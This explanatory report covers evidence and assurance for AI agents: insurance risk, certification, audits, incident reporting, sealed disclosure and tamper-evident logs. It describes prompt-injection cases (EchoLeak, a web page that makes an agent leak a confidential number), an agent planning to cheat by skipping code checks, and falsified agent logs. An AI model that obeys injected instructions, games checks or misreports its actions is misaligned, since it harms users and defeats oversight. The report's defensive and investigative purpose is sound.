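An insurer can be in trouble if its clients all depend on the same control, even if every client's application is true. Suppose it insures 200 operators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss in a given year. Its expected payout is $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is less than one in 10,000. But if all 200 operators use the same filter, and the losses occur only when it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $100 million. The expected payout is still $1 million a year, but a small insurer might not survive a $100 million loss.

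Lyons gives a manufacturing example in which a badly adjusted AI vision system approves an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little past data for estimating how often such failures will happen.

No client can tell the insurer which dependencies it shares with other clients, because no client knows what the others use. The insurer has to ask each one which model, filter and hosting company it depends on, then count how many clients depend on each. Clients that regard these choices as trade secrets could supply hashes of the files instead, which would show the insurer that 80 clients run an identical filter without revealing how the filter works. Comparing hashes would still miss some shared risks. Two versions of the same software, such as 4.2 and 4.3, have different hashes but could easily share a fault, and an operator that rents its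 model may have no file to hash.

### AIUC-1

Insurers and buyers can make checking cheaper if many of them accept the same certificate. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from an American firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that it has 51 requirements, on topics such as human oversight and password handling. For each requirement, a company needs a written policy, a technical safeguard, a working procedure, and quarterly tests in which outsiders attack the system. Certification comes with insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard aims to prevent.

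AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. Schellman, one of the accredited audit firms, says that AIUC also helps applicants fix gaps before the audit, while Schellman acts only as an assessor. A company that helps its clients pass and also decides whether they have passed has a conflict of interest. Stan sees the insurance as a safeguard, since somebody has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. The strength of that safeguard depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear itself, rather than other insurers at Lloyd's.

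In October, the AICPA, the accountants' institute that sets the SOC 2 criteria, formed a partnership with AIUC. The two describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). As an established professional body, the AICPA could provide some outside oversight if it has a say in who may conduct the audits and how.

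For the September claim, a certificate would be good evidence that the operator had a filter that could withstand some attacks, but quarterly tests in August and November would miss September's outage.

### AIUC's proposals to the Financial Stability Board

In July 2026, AIUC commented on the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance on how banks and similar institutions should adopt AI. The Board is an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's proposals also suit other buyers, such as retailers, because they face much the same problem as banks when they rely on an AI supplier's controls.

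AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that a test of the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment has suitable controls. A bank that gives an agent access to payments has created a system that the model's developer never tested. For high-risk uses, AIUC therefore suggests a package of evidence about the system as the bank has set it up. The package might include:

- what the agent may do, and the limits on it
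- the versions of the model, prompts and tools, and the agent's permissions
- how the testers worked, what counted as a pass, and what the tests couldn't show
- the problems they found, the repairs, and any exceptions with their expiry dates
- incidents and near misses since the agent went into use
- the suppliers' duties to give notice of changes and allow audits.

For the chat agent, such a package would identify filter 4.2, include its test results, and list the September outage as an incident. An insurer could read it without seeing any customer's messages.

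The package goes out of date when the system changes, so AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a different model or model version, new prompts or safety settings, new tools, wider permissions, changes to monitoring, and a move to another host. The institution would normally recheck only the parts that a change affects. If the operator replaced filter 4.2 with 4.3, the institution would repeat the filter tests but could keep its existing review of staff access.

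The list is long enough that an actively maintained agent might trigger a notice every week, and a buyer will probably stop reading notices that come so often. AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable" of altering the risk or a control's effectiveness. This would exclude trivial updates, but in a contract with a supplier, the supplier would often be the one judging which updates are trivial. The buyer can limit that discretion by naming a few changes that always require notice, such as any new version of the filter or any new way for messages to reach customers.

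AIUC also recommends execution records in place of reasoning traces, the chains of thought that models write out. A trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a buyer who relies on it could be wrongly reassured. An execution record lists the system's inputs and outputs, the tools it used and their results, the permissions it exercised, the decisions of its filters, and any human approval. For example, a record from the filter's server with a time and a decision would be evidence that filter 4.2 had run, but the agent's own statement that "I checked this message for personal data" would not.

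Execution records can be as sensitive as reasoning traces, because the inputs and outputs are the customers' messages. The operator would have to keep the full record and share only parts of it, such as the filter's decision and the time. This is easier with an execution record, which has separate fields, than with free text that might mention a customer's illness in any sentence.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It describes its recommendations as vendor-neutral, and none of them requires AIUC-1. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence". This risk applies to AIUC-1 too, because if an insurer accepted the certificate from 200 clients, one flaw in the tests could make the insurer wrong about all of them.

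### Questionnaires and audit rights

Procurement teams usually start by sending suppliers a questionnaire. The answers have the same weakness as the form ICS signed, because they come from the supplier and the buyer rarely tests them. Specific questions make the answers easier to test. A supplier can honestly answer yes to "Do you filter messages for personal data?" even if the filter checks only some of them. If the buyer instead asks how many messages the agent sent last month, how many the filter checked and who counted them, the supplier has to give numbers that can later be compared with the records.

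A buyer can take its questions from published guidelines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of controls for AI services. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explains how to audit a company that buys such services. The auditor should confirm that the company's contracts include audit requirements for suppliers, that the company doesn't rely only on suppliers' own audits, and that it reviews changes such as new model versions. When a supplier says it has fixed a problem, the auditor should look for supporting evidence. A procurement team can cite these guidelines to a reluctant supplier, since the buyer's own auditor may ask for the same material.

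A catalogue like this makes a buyer less likely to forget to ask about a control, but the buyer still has to ask what each control covers.

Many large buyers negotiate an audit right, which lets them or their auditor inspect the supplier. Suppliers tend to limit this right, for instance to one visit a year at the buyer's expense, or offer a SOC 2 report instead. They have good reason to, since an operator with 3,000 customers can't host an inspection for each one or safely show them all its filter's rules. A joint audit on behalf of many buyers avoids most of these problems. A single buyer may get more from a narrower right, such as prompt notice of every outage and a monthly count of its own messages.

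The buyer can often check that count against its own record of the chats on its website. Suppose a retailer's customers received 50,000 of the two million messages in September. The retailer can compare its own total with the number of its messages that the filter checked. The operator's overall figure of 99.98 per cent wouldn't be enough, because if all 400 unchecked messages went to that retailer's customers, its own coverage would be 99.2 per cent. The comparison reveals nothing about the operator's other customers, and the retailer already has the right to see its own messages.

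### Machine-readable evidence in FedRAMP 20x

Questionnaires and reports take a long time to read, and they describe a system only at one point in time or over one past period. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, traditionally relied on very long written descriptions of a supplier's security. In 2025 it began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, in which suppliers show that they meet a set of security indicators, using automated checks with machine-readable results where possible.

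The chat agent's operator could replace the paragraph about its filter with a small signed file, published each day, that lists the hash of the filter on every live server, the number of messages sent and checked, and the start and end of each interruption. A buyer's software could raise an alert when the share of messages checked fell below 99.9 per cent or the hash changed. The buyer would learn of the 6 October change to filter 4.3 within a day, instead of at the next annual review.

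Automation makes the evidence more recent and easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. A file built from the filter's own log would still omit the 400 messages, so a person who understands the system has to examine how the automated check gets its numbers before anyone relies on it. After that, the automated check can run again with little extra work until the system changes.

Such files are most useful to buyers when suppliers use the same format. The US government buys enough to insist on a common format. A retailer can't, but it can benefit if a supplier produces the files for government customers and offers them to everyone else.

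### Claims that pass through several suppliers

The retailer buys its agent from the operator, which may rent a model from a developer and run it on another company's servers. When the operator promises that nobody keeps the retailer's data, it is partly repeating promises from companies the retailer has never dealt with. Some providers were found to have ignored zero-retention settings, which shows that a company several steps removed from the customer can break such a promise.

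The more companies the retailer's data passes through, the less likely it is that all of them will keep their promises. If there are three companies, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. A fourth such company would lower it to about 81 per cent. The retailer can't make this estimate without knowing how many companies there are, so a list of them is the first thing to ask for.

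An operator can't give its customers rights it doesn't have. If the developer refuses to let the operator inspect its servers, a clause that lets a retailer inspect the operator's "all systems that handle customer data" won't get the retailer access to those servers. The operator should tell the retailer which parts of a claim it can prove itself and which depend on another company's assurances. For example, it can prove that the filter ran on its own machines, but may have only the developer's contractual promise that the prompts were deleted.

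Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a supplier kept a promise in its contract. CoWorx, a staffing company, hired Congruity 360 to provide the virtual machines that ran its web applications. After a ransomware attack on CoWorx in 2024, its insurer, part of Chubb, paid more than $500,000. The insurer then sued Congruity and a cybersecurity company, alleging that Congruity never set up multi-factor authentication for network logins, which its contract clearly required.

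If the allegation is right, the contract term didn't protect CoWorx from the attack, because apparently nobody had checked whether Congruity was complying. The term did give the insurer a way to try to recover its money. An insurer therefore has a reason to read its client's supplier contracts before setting a premium, and a procurement team that negotiates a precise term may also help its employer get cheaper insurance.

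### What small buyers can obtain

A shop with ten employees can't negotiate the right to audit a large AI company and usually has to accept the standard contract, but it can still get several useful things.

The shop can ask for the supplier's SOC 2 report, or the public summary if the supplier refuses. It can also ask for the scope of any AIUC-1 certificate, since the certificate might cover a different product. If the supplier handles personal data on the shop's behalf under the GDPR, the contract must require the supplier to allow audits and provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, whatever the shop's size. The supplier will probably respond with its standard reports, but if they don't cover the shop's case, the shop has a legal basis for asking further questions.

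The shop can also run its own tests. An employee could pose as a customer and try to get the agent to repeat an invented card number. If the agent repeats it, the shop has learned in an afternoon that the filter can fail. If the filter blocks it 20 times out of 20, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15 per cent on the failure rate for messages of that kind, which isn't much assurance.

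Small buyers can split the cost of an audit. If 20 shops that use the same agent commission a $30,000 audit through their trade association, each pays $1,500. The operator is also more likely to cooperate with 20 customers than with one.

The most reliable protection may be to depend less on the claim. If the agent doesn't need customers' addresses to answer questions about opening hours, the shop can withhold them, so the filter has less to catch. A monthly contract instead of a three-year one lets the shop leave if the evidence changes.

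### What insurers and buyers need from an interface

Insurers and procurement teams need dated answers to a small set of questions, in a form that stays the same from month to month.

| Stage | Insurer | Procurement team |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The filter's coverage in recent months, signed, with a commitment to the records behind it | The same figures, and the scope of any report or certificate |
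| During the contract | Monthly counts and the times of any outages | The count for its own customers' messages, to compare with its own records |
| When the system changes | Notice of changes that affect the controls named in the policy | Notice early enough to object or leave |
| After a loss | Whether the filter was running at a particular minute, from records fixed before the claim | Which of its own customers' messages the filter missed |
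| Across suppliers | The model, filter and host each client uses, to add up shared exposure | A list of the companies that handle its data, and what each can prove |

If an insurer needs only a threshold such as "above 99.9 per cent in every month" to set the premium, the insured company can commit to the exact figures without revealing them until an insurance claim makes them necessary.

The parties should also agree in advance on what happens when the operator reports a fault. If the operator could lose its insurance or its largest customer over any outage, its engineers would have a reason not to look for outages. A contract could treat a gap that the operator reports within, say, three days as a fault to repair, perhaps with a small refund, and allow cancellation only for false statements and for gaps that the operator concealed.

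## Incident responders: getting enough evidence after something goes wrong

Suppose a shopper complains on 16 September that a retailer's chat agent showed them a stranger's home address two days earlier. The responder has to explain that one message instead of estimating a rate, and has only hours to do it because the agent may still be showing people's addresses. An insurer can wait for the monthly count of unchecked messages, and an auditor can spend weeks on a sample.

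The address could have leaked during the nine-minute outage on the 14th, when 400 messages went unchecked, or the filter could have missed it at another time. Which is more likely depends on how well the filter works. Suppose strangers' addresses appear equally often in checked and unchecked messages. If the filter catches 99 per cent of them, the 400 unchecked messages would account for only about 2 per cent of the leaks, because the filter would miss far more among the other 1,999,600. If it catches 99.99 per cent, the outage would account for about two-thirds. To find out which kind of leak this was, the responder needs the time of the message and the filter's decision on it, if there was one. Somebody would still have to read the chat to learn how the address got into the message.

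### Who is investigating

The operator's own team can start investigating immediately, with full access to the operator's servers, logs and staff. If the operator rents its model, the team has to ask the developer for anything recorded on the servers that run the model. The team's findings may also stay inside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that companies' internal analyses are mostly private, follow no common standard and are not checked by outsiders, and that companies have little incentive to share some of what they find.

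A forensic firm's contract sets what it can access, usually including copies of disks and logs. The firm has experience of other incidents and is somewhat independent of the engineers who built the system. But its client is the operator or the operator's lawyers, so the retailer may never see its report.

The retailer can expect the records of its own customers' chats and anything else its contract promises. The shopper may have only a screenshot. The person whose address leaked may know nothing until somebody tells them. They can then use privacy law to request their own data, but not the filter's rules. Customers sometimes hold evidence that the operator lacks, such as the permissions they gave an agent on their own computer. They can also save a lot of time by supplying a chat's identification number. Ezell and colleagues note that when a user's complaint includes this number, OpenAI can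 use it to find the matching logs.

A public agency can demand more evidence than any customer can, but it usually arrives later. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse an AI incident in depth.

### What it takes to reconstruct an incident

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an AI agent's failures into three groups. System factors come from how the agent was built, such as a filter rule that doesn't recognise foreign addresses. Contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as a database that returns the wrong customer's order. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles a task, such as confusing two customers with the same surname. One leak can have a cause in each group, and each cause needs a different repair.

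A vulnerability called EchoLeak shows how little outsiders can establish from public information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, and public notices described what had happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from those notices whether Copilot had treated the hidden instructions as a user's request, or had identified them as coming from another source and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the records of changes to Copilot's defences, and they would need much of the same material to judge whether the fix was adequate.

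The table adapts Ezell and colleagues' list of evidence to the chat agent, and adds human approvals.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Would a hash or summary do? |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, filter and settings | Whether anything had changed, and what to replay | Yes, to identify them, but a replay needs the system itself |
| Inputs and outputs | Where the address came from and who saw it | No, somebody has to read this chat, though not other chats |
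| Tool calls | Which record the agent requested and what came back | Partly. The tool's name is harmless, but the request may contain the leaked data |
| Permissions used | Whether the agent could reach data it didn't need | Yes, a list is enough, without any passwords |
| Control decisions | Whether the filter ran and what it decided | Yes, but explaining a wrong decision takes the rules |
| Human approvals | Who agreed to an action, and on what information | Partly. A job title can replace a name, but not what the person saw |
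| Times | The order of events, and whether the message fell within the outage | No, they have to be exact |

A hash is useful to a responder mainly for checking a copy that somebody already has. If the retailer kept the chat, the operator can show that its own copy is identical by sending only the hash. Timestamps need more care than they usually get, because a server clock that is two minutes fast could wrongly place a message inside or outside a nine-minute outage.

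Reasoning traces are unreliable as proof, but they can give a responder a lead to check against the tool calls. In one OpenAI test that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent's trace clearly showed its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code.

Sometimes the only way to test an explanation is to run the chat again. That requires the same model version, settings and surrounding software, as well as the data the tools returned in the original chat, because the order database will have changed since. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access on site or through a secure connection. Even then, they may be left with several possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage, so a responder should report any explanation the evidence could not rule out.

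Repairs can destroy this evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and installing filter 4.3 may overwrite 4.2. The team should copy the affected machines and record the copies' hashes before changing anything, or switch off only the agent's access to addresses if copying would take too long. Some harm, such as a leaked address, can't be repaired, because nobody can make the shopper forget it. *AIR* (2026) tests an automated incident-response system on three kinds of AI agent. It scores detection, recovery and the prevention of repeats separately, and leaves out the recovery score where the damage is irreversible.

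### Reporting deadlines

Responders may also have to report to a government before they know the cause. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, as amended in July 2026. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most powerful general-purpose models and binds the developers that sign it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final form, set the American reporting deadlines.

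| Rule | Who reports | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
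| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |

The EU's 15-day reporting deadline is an outer limit. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the high-risk rules that the July amendments postponed, but it will probably apply to few systems until those rules take effect. For many systems, that will be on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

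The American laws cover few events. Both define a critical safety incident as one of four things: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If a model escaped and broke into another company's computers but nobody was hurt, the incident would not count as a loss of control under either law, though it might count as deception.

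The leaked address is covered by the GDPR, not by any of the four rules. The retailer must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The operator must tell the retailer of a breach without undue delay. If the retailer learned of the leak at 10 a.m. on 16 September, it would have until 10 a.m. on 19 September.

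First reports require very little protected content. California and New York require the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Both states let developers amend the report later and exempt it from public-records requests. Under the EU code, developers must report more, including the harm and the chain of events, but they can submit the root-cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs, later. They must also update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

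Operators should record when they learned each fact about an incident as carefully as they record what happened. The draft EU form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date of the incident, the time of its detection and the date the company realised it had to report. Suppose a monitor raised an alarm about an outage on 14 September and nobody read it until the 16th. The operator would have to explain the delay, and without a record of both dates it might seem to be hiding that delay.

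Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule restricts investigations and doesn't require anyone to leave a dangerous system running.

### Privilege and deletion

An operator that expects a lawsuit has to preserve evidence, but it will want to keep its own analysis of that evidence from the other side. Its lawyers therefore often hire the forensic firm, hoping that legal privilege will cover the firm's report. Engineers may also write less down, and the operator may keep the report from insurers and customers.

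Hiring a forensic firm through lawyers doesn't always protect its report from disclosure. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give a forensic report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway.

Privilege generally protects legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit, not the underlying facts. A filter's record of its decision at 15:12 doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer later reads it. An operator can therefore keep a factual timeline of versions, times and counts, which it can give to the retailer, the insurer and the regulator, separate from its lawyers' assessment of who is to blame. The operator should start the timeline on the first day, because facts and advice are harder to separate once they are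 in the same report. Fear of self-incrimination is a weaker reason for silence than it may seem, because the Commission makes clear that reporting an incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Privacy law, by contrast, requires operators to delete personal data they no longer need. If this operator deletes chats after 30 days, the chat of 14 September will be gone by mid-October, and a responder who starts work on 20 October will find only counts and hashes. Keeping everything would break the operator's promise to its customers. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted for months and affected many people unconnected to the case.

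Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a limited period by default, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and keeping logs longer for agents that could do more damage, such as by spending a user's money. A narrow, automatic hold would suit the chat agent. Whenever the filter stops, the system would pause deletion of the messages that skipped it. In September, that would have held 400 messages out of two million. Privacy law generally allows an operator to keep data it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim, but a hold on 400 messages is much easier to justify than one on all two million.

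This kind of hold would miss a leak that happened while the filter was running, so a customer's complaint should also trigger a hold. With zero data retention, there may be no data to hold, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. In that case, the responder would have to rely on the retailer's copy of the chat.

### Letting a report out of a sealed system

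Some operators run their AI inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) so that even their own staff can't read the chats. Responders then need a way to get a diagnosis out of the TEE. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that provides one. Under its "confine or declare" principle, a user's data and anything derived from it stay inside the TEE unless the system first records the release.

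A release takes three steps:

1. Software in the sealed machine prepares a declaration with the user's identity, the exact content, the recipient and the reason.
2. A second sealed machine adds the declaration to a tamper-evident log and confirms that it has done so.
3. The software sends the content to the named recipient. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.

The rule covers reports to the provider (the company that runs the service) and an agent's tool calls, including web searches. The user can read every declaration about their own data. The log numbers these declarations in order and signs the latest number, so a user who has every declaration up to that number knows none is missing. The provider can read only the declarations addressed to it, and sees the same text as the user.

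The researchers demonstrated an investigation with invented data. They gave an agent a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked it for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address without telling the user. The agent sent the number and gave only the opening hours in its answer, but the log contained the whole outgoing request.

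The user's side then sent the provider a summary of the problem with the number removed. An investigating agent inside the sealed machine read the saved chat and found that the instruction came from the web page, not the user. It wrote a short report that left out the number, and the system declared the report before delivering it. The provider got a diagnosis without seeing the secret, and the user could check exactly what the provider had received.

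This was a single demonstration, and the investigating agent itself decided what to black out. CORDE records what information leaves but does not restrict it, so if the agent had left the number in, CORDE would have recorded the mistake and delivered the report anyway.

The recording worked well in larger tests. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 simulated tasks, such as using shopping and music services, with and without CORDE. The average task took 154.34 seconds with it and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44 per cent. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a declaration. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, no requests or reports were sent out. The log could handle about 880 declarations a second, while the chat agent's two million messages in September averaged less than one a second. The researchers say these tests do not formally prove security.

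CORDE depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware and its manufacturer are trustworthy, and somebody competent has reviewed the software, including parts that the researchers' automated checker doesn't analyse.
- The provider avoids misconduct that users could detect. It could, for example, declare a scrambled text that only it can read, and the design relies on the fear of exposure to prevent this.
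- The log survives. A bad enough crash could leave users unable to retrieve their old records, although they would see an error and not a false list.
- Users look at their records. A declaration that nobody reads won't expose anything.

CORDE would have helped only partly with the leaked address. It doesn't treat a private reply to the user as a release, so the message that showed the shopper a stranger's address would have had no declaration. If the order database was outside the sealed machine, the agent's request to it would have had a declaration and might have shown that the agent looked up the wrong order. The investigating agent could then have read the chat and reported the cause without showing the chat to the operator's staff.

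### Does an emergency route undermine the promise?

A customer who chose a sealed system because nobody could read their chats may feel cheated to learn that reports can leave it. Once there is a way to release reports, the provider can call more and more things an emergency, an attacker can try to exploit it, and a government can demand that the provider use it. A record of the release comes too late to protect someone whose safety depends on secrecy, such as a journalist's source.

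The case for a declared route for diagnostic data is that a useful agent already has ways to send data out. It can't search the web or look up an order without sending something. A provider that can't diagnose failures will also be under pressure to build its own route, possibly where customers can't see it. A declared route at least lets customers find out what left, who received it and why. A promise that nothing leaves without a record customers can read is weaker than a promise that nothing leaves, but it is easier to check.

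That is a good answer for most shoppers, who would accept a 150-word report if it stopped the agent from leaking addresses. But the journalist's source needs limits on what can leave as well as a record. Shiina and colleagues point to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reviews chats automatically and releases only predefined safety signals, and suggest that CORDE could complement it. Even so, 100 signals with 16 possible values each could together carry as much information as 50 characters of text, enough for a home address. An operator should limit the number of releases per customer as well as the size of each.

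The operator could make abuse harder by also requiring the customer's consent, or approval from two people who don't report to each other, and by alerting the customer to each release instead of waiting for them to check the log. Court orders that forbid telling the customer are harder to handle because CORDE makes every declaration available to the user, so the operator's exception for legal orders would have to cover them too.

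### What a responder needs from an interface

Responders need the answers in the order in which they have to make decisions.

| When | What the responder needs |
|---|---|
| Within an hour | A search by chat number or time that shows whether the filter checked the message and which versions were running, and a button that suspends deletion |
| Within a day | The full record of the one chat, including tool calls and permissions, and a count of other messages with the same fault |
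| Within three days | A factual timeline for the authority and affected customers, with any gaps marked |
| Later | The preserved versions for a replay, and a sealed copy of the evidence for insurers and courts |

The search has to work even at night, when the lawyer who normally approves access is unavailable. The operator can authorise a few people in advance to open a single chat in an emergency, and have the system log each use and alert a manager. Rehearsing once or twice a year with a planted fake address would show whether those people can find the right message before the operator deletes it.

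## Tamper-evident logs and signed receipts

A responder who receives the filter's records for 14 September needs to know that nobody edited them after the complaint. The operator can make editing detectable by writing each filter decision into a tamper-evident log and giving outsiders a new short fingerprint of the log as it grows. Outsiders can then check individual decisions without reading other customers' messages. Showing that the log is complete is much harder, and that was the problem in September.

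### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each new hash also covers the one before it. If e1, e2 and e3 are the first three filter decisions and h0 is a fixed starting value, the server computes

h1 = hash(h0, e1), h2 = hash(h1, e2), h3 = hash(h2, e3)

and so on. If someone later changes e2, then h2 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But the calculation needs no secret, so the operator could change e2 and recompute everything that follows. The chain protects an entry only once an outsider holds a later hash. If the operator sends the latest hash to a retailer every evening, it can secretly rewrite only the entries it has added since then.

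Checking a single decision in a long chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that the fifth entry belongs to the chain that ends with September's last hash, the retailer would need every later entry. Even if each entry were only a 32-byte fingerprint, they would total about 64 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes this check much smaller by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes. With four entries, the server computes

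- a = hash(e1), b = hash(e2), c = hash(e3), d = hash(e4)
- p = hash(a, b), q = hash(c, d)
- R = hash(p, q).

The last value, R, is the root. It is a fingerprint of all four entries, and the operator signs and publishes it.

Suppose the retailer has e3 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The operator sends d and p, which together make an inclusion proof. The retailer hashes e3 to get c, combines c with d to get q, then combines p with q and compares the result with R. If they match, e3 is in the log, and the retailer has seen only hashes of the other entries.

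Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, a proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The September log has 1,999,600 entries, so a proof has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of a log. Suppose the operator adds three entries to the four above. The new root is hash(R, t), where t is a hash covering entries five to seven. The operator sends t, and a retailer that kept R computes hash(R, t) and compares it with the new root. A match shows that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The example comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, in which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Most consistency proofs need more than one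 hash, but a proof for the September log needs at most 22.

### What goes in a receipt

Each entry in the log can be a receipt for one filter decision. For the chat agent, it might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | 899,214 | Reveals gaps, and allows matching with the chat platform's records |
| Time | 14 September, 11:42:08 | Places the decision before or after an outage |
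| Message | hash(r, message) | Identifies the text without revealing it |
| Filter | Hash of version 4.2 | Shows which program the server reported using |
| Settings | Hash of the rules in force | Reveals a change to the rules |
| Decision | Pass | States the outcome |
| Saved | Yes | States whether the record was on disk when the server issued the receipt |
| Signature | Made with the server's key | Ties the receipt to the server |

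The filter field is useful only if it identifies the program that made the decision. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that calculates the field's hash from the same policy text it evaluates. This prevents an engineer from accidentally labeling a version 4.1 decision as version 4.2, but an operator could still mislabel decisions deliberately by replacing the whole prototype.

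The r in the message field is a secret random value, like the one in the commitment to the number of flagged messages. Without it, anyone could guess a message and check the guess by hashing it, and many of the agent's messages are as predictable as "Your order has shipped". Card numbers are not much harder to guess. If an attacker knows the standard wording around a 16-digit card number, its first six digits (which identify the bank) and its last four (which shops print on receipts), only 100,000 valid numbers fit, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second.

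The server therefore picks a new r for every message. The operator gives each retailer the r values for its own messages, so the retailer can recompute the hashes from its copies of the chats. When the operator deletes a message, it should delete r too. The log remains valid, but nobody can use it to test guesses about the deleted text.

### What the size and timing of records reveal

The size of an encrypted record can reveal something about its contents. If receipts for blocked messages list the rules that matched, they will be longer than the others, and a company that stores the encrypted receipts could count the blocked messages from the file sizes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026), a proposal first posted in November 2025, gives a medical example in which unusually large records may correspond to scans or long clinical notes.

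Kao's solution is a record with a fixed number of fields, each of a fixed length. The software hashes each aspect of an event, such as its input, its output or the model version, and signs the full set. Because a hash is always the same length, a two-word reply and a long medical report produce records of the same size. Kao has found that 8 to 12 fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. In tests with synthetic events, a single processor thread took 28.4 microseconds per record, which is about 35,000 records a second.

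Kao's fields are hashes computed without a secret random value. If a field can only be "pass" or "block", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Kao lets each system's designer decide what goes into a field before hashing, and the designer should add a random value to any field that needs to stay secret.

Records of equal size can still reveal when something happened, which Kao's design does not address. If the operator published each receipt immediately, someone who knew that a neighbour was chatting with a pharmacy at 23:40 could pick out the neighbour's receipts. The operator can avoid this by publishing only a root once an hour and keeping the exact times inside the receipts for responders. The number of entries would still show how busy the agent was. Dummy entries could hide that, but an auditor would have to subtract them before calculating coverage.

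### A valid log can be incomplete or false

The September log would pass every check described so far, because the 400 messages that skipped the filter have no entries to check.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures can't show that a log is complete. Suppose the agent either sent only the 1,999,600 messages in its September log or also sent 400 that skipped the filter. The operator's log, signatures and published roots would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only those can't tell which happened. The auditor therefore can't safely conclude that the filter checked every message, since that is false in the second case.

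Disproving the claim takes less evidence. One delivered message without a filter decision is enough, if the log for that period is intact. If a disk failure destroyed part of the log, the missing decision may once have existed. Zhao would then call the claim undecidable and name the lost record, instead of reporting a violation.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would detect a record that was wrong from the start. They made aider, a program that runs an AI coding agent, falsify its own record as it worked. In 14 runs it omitted one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

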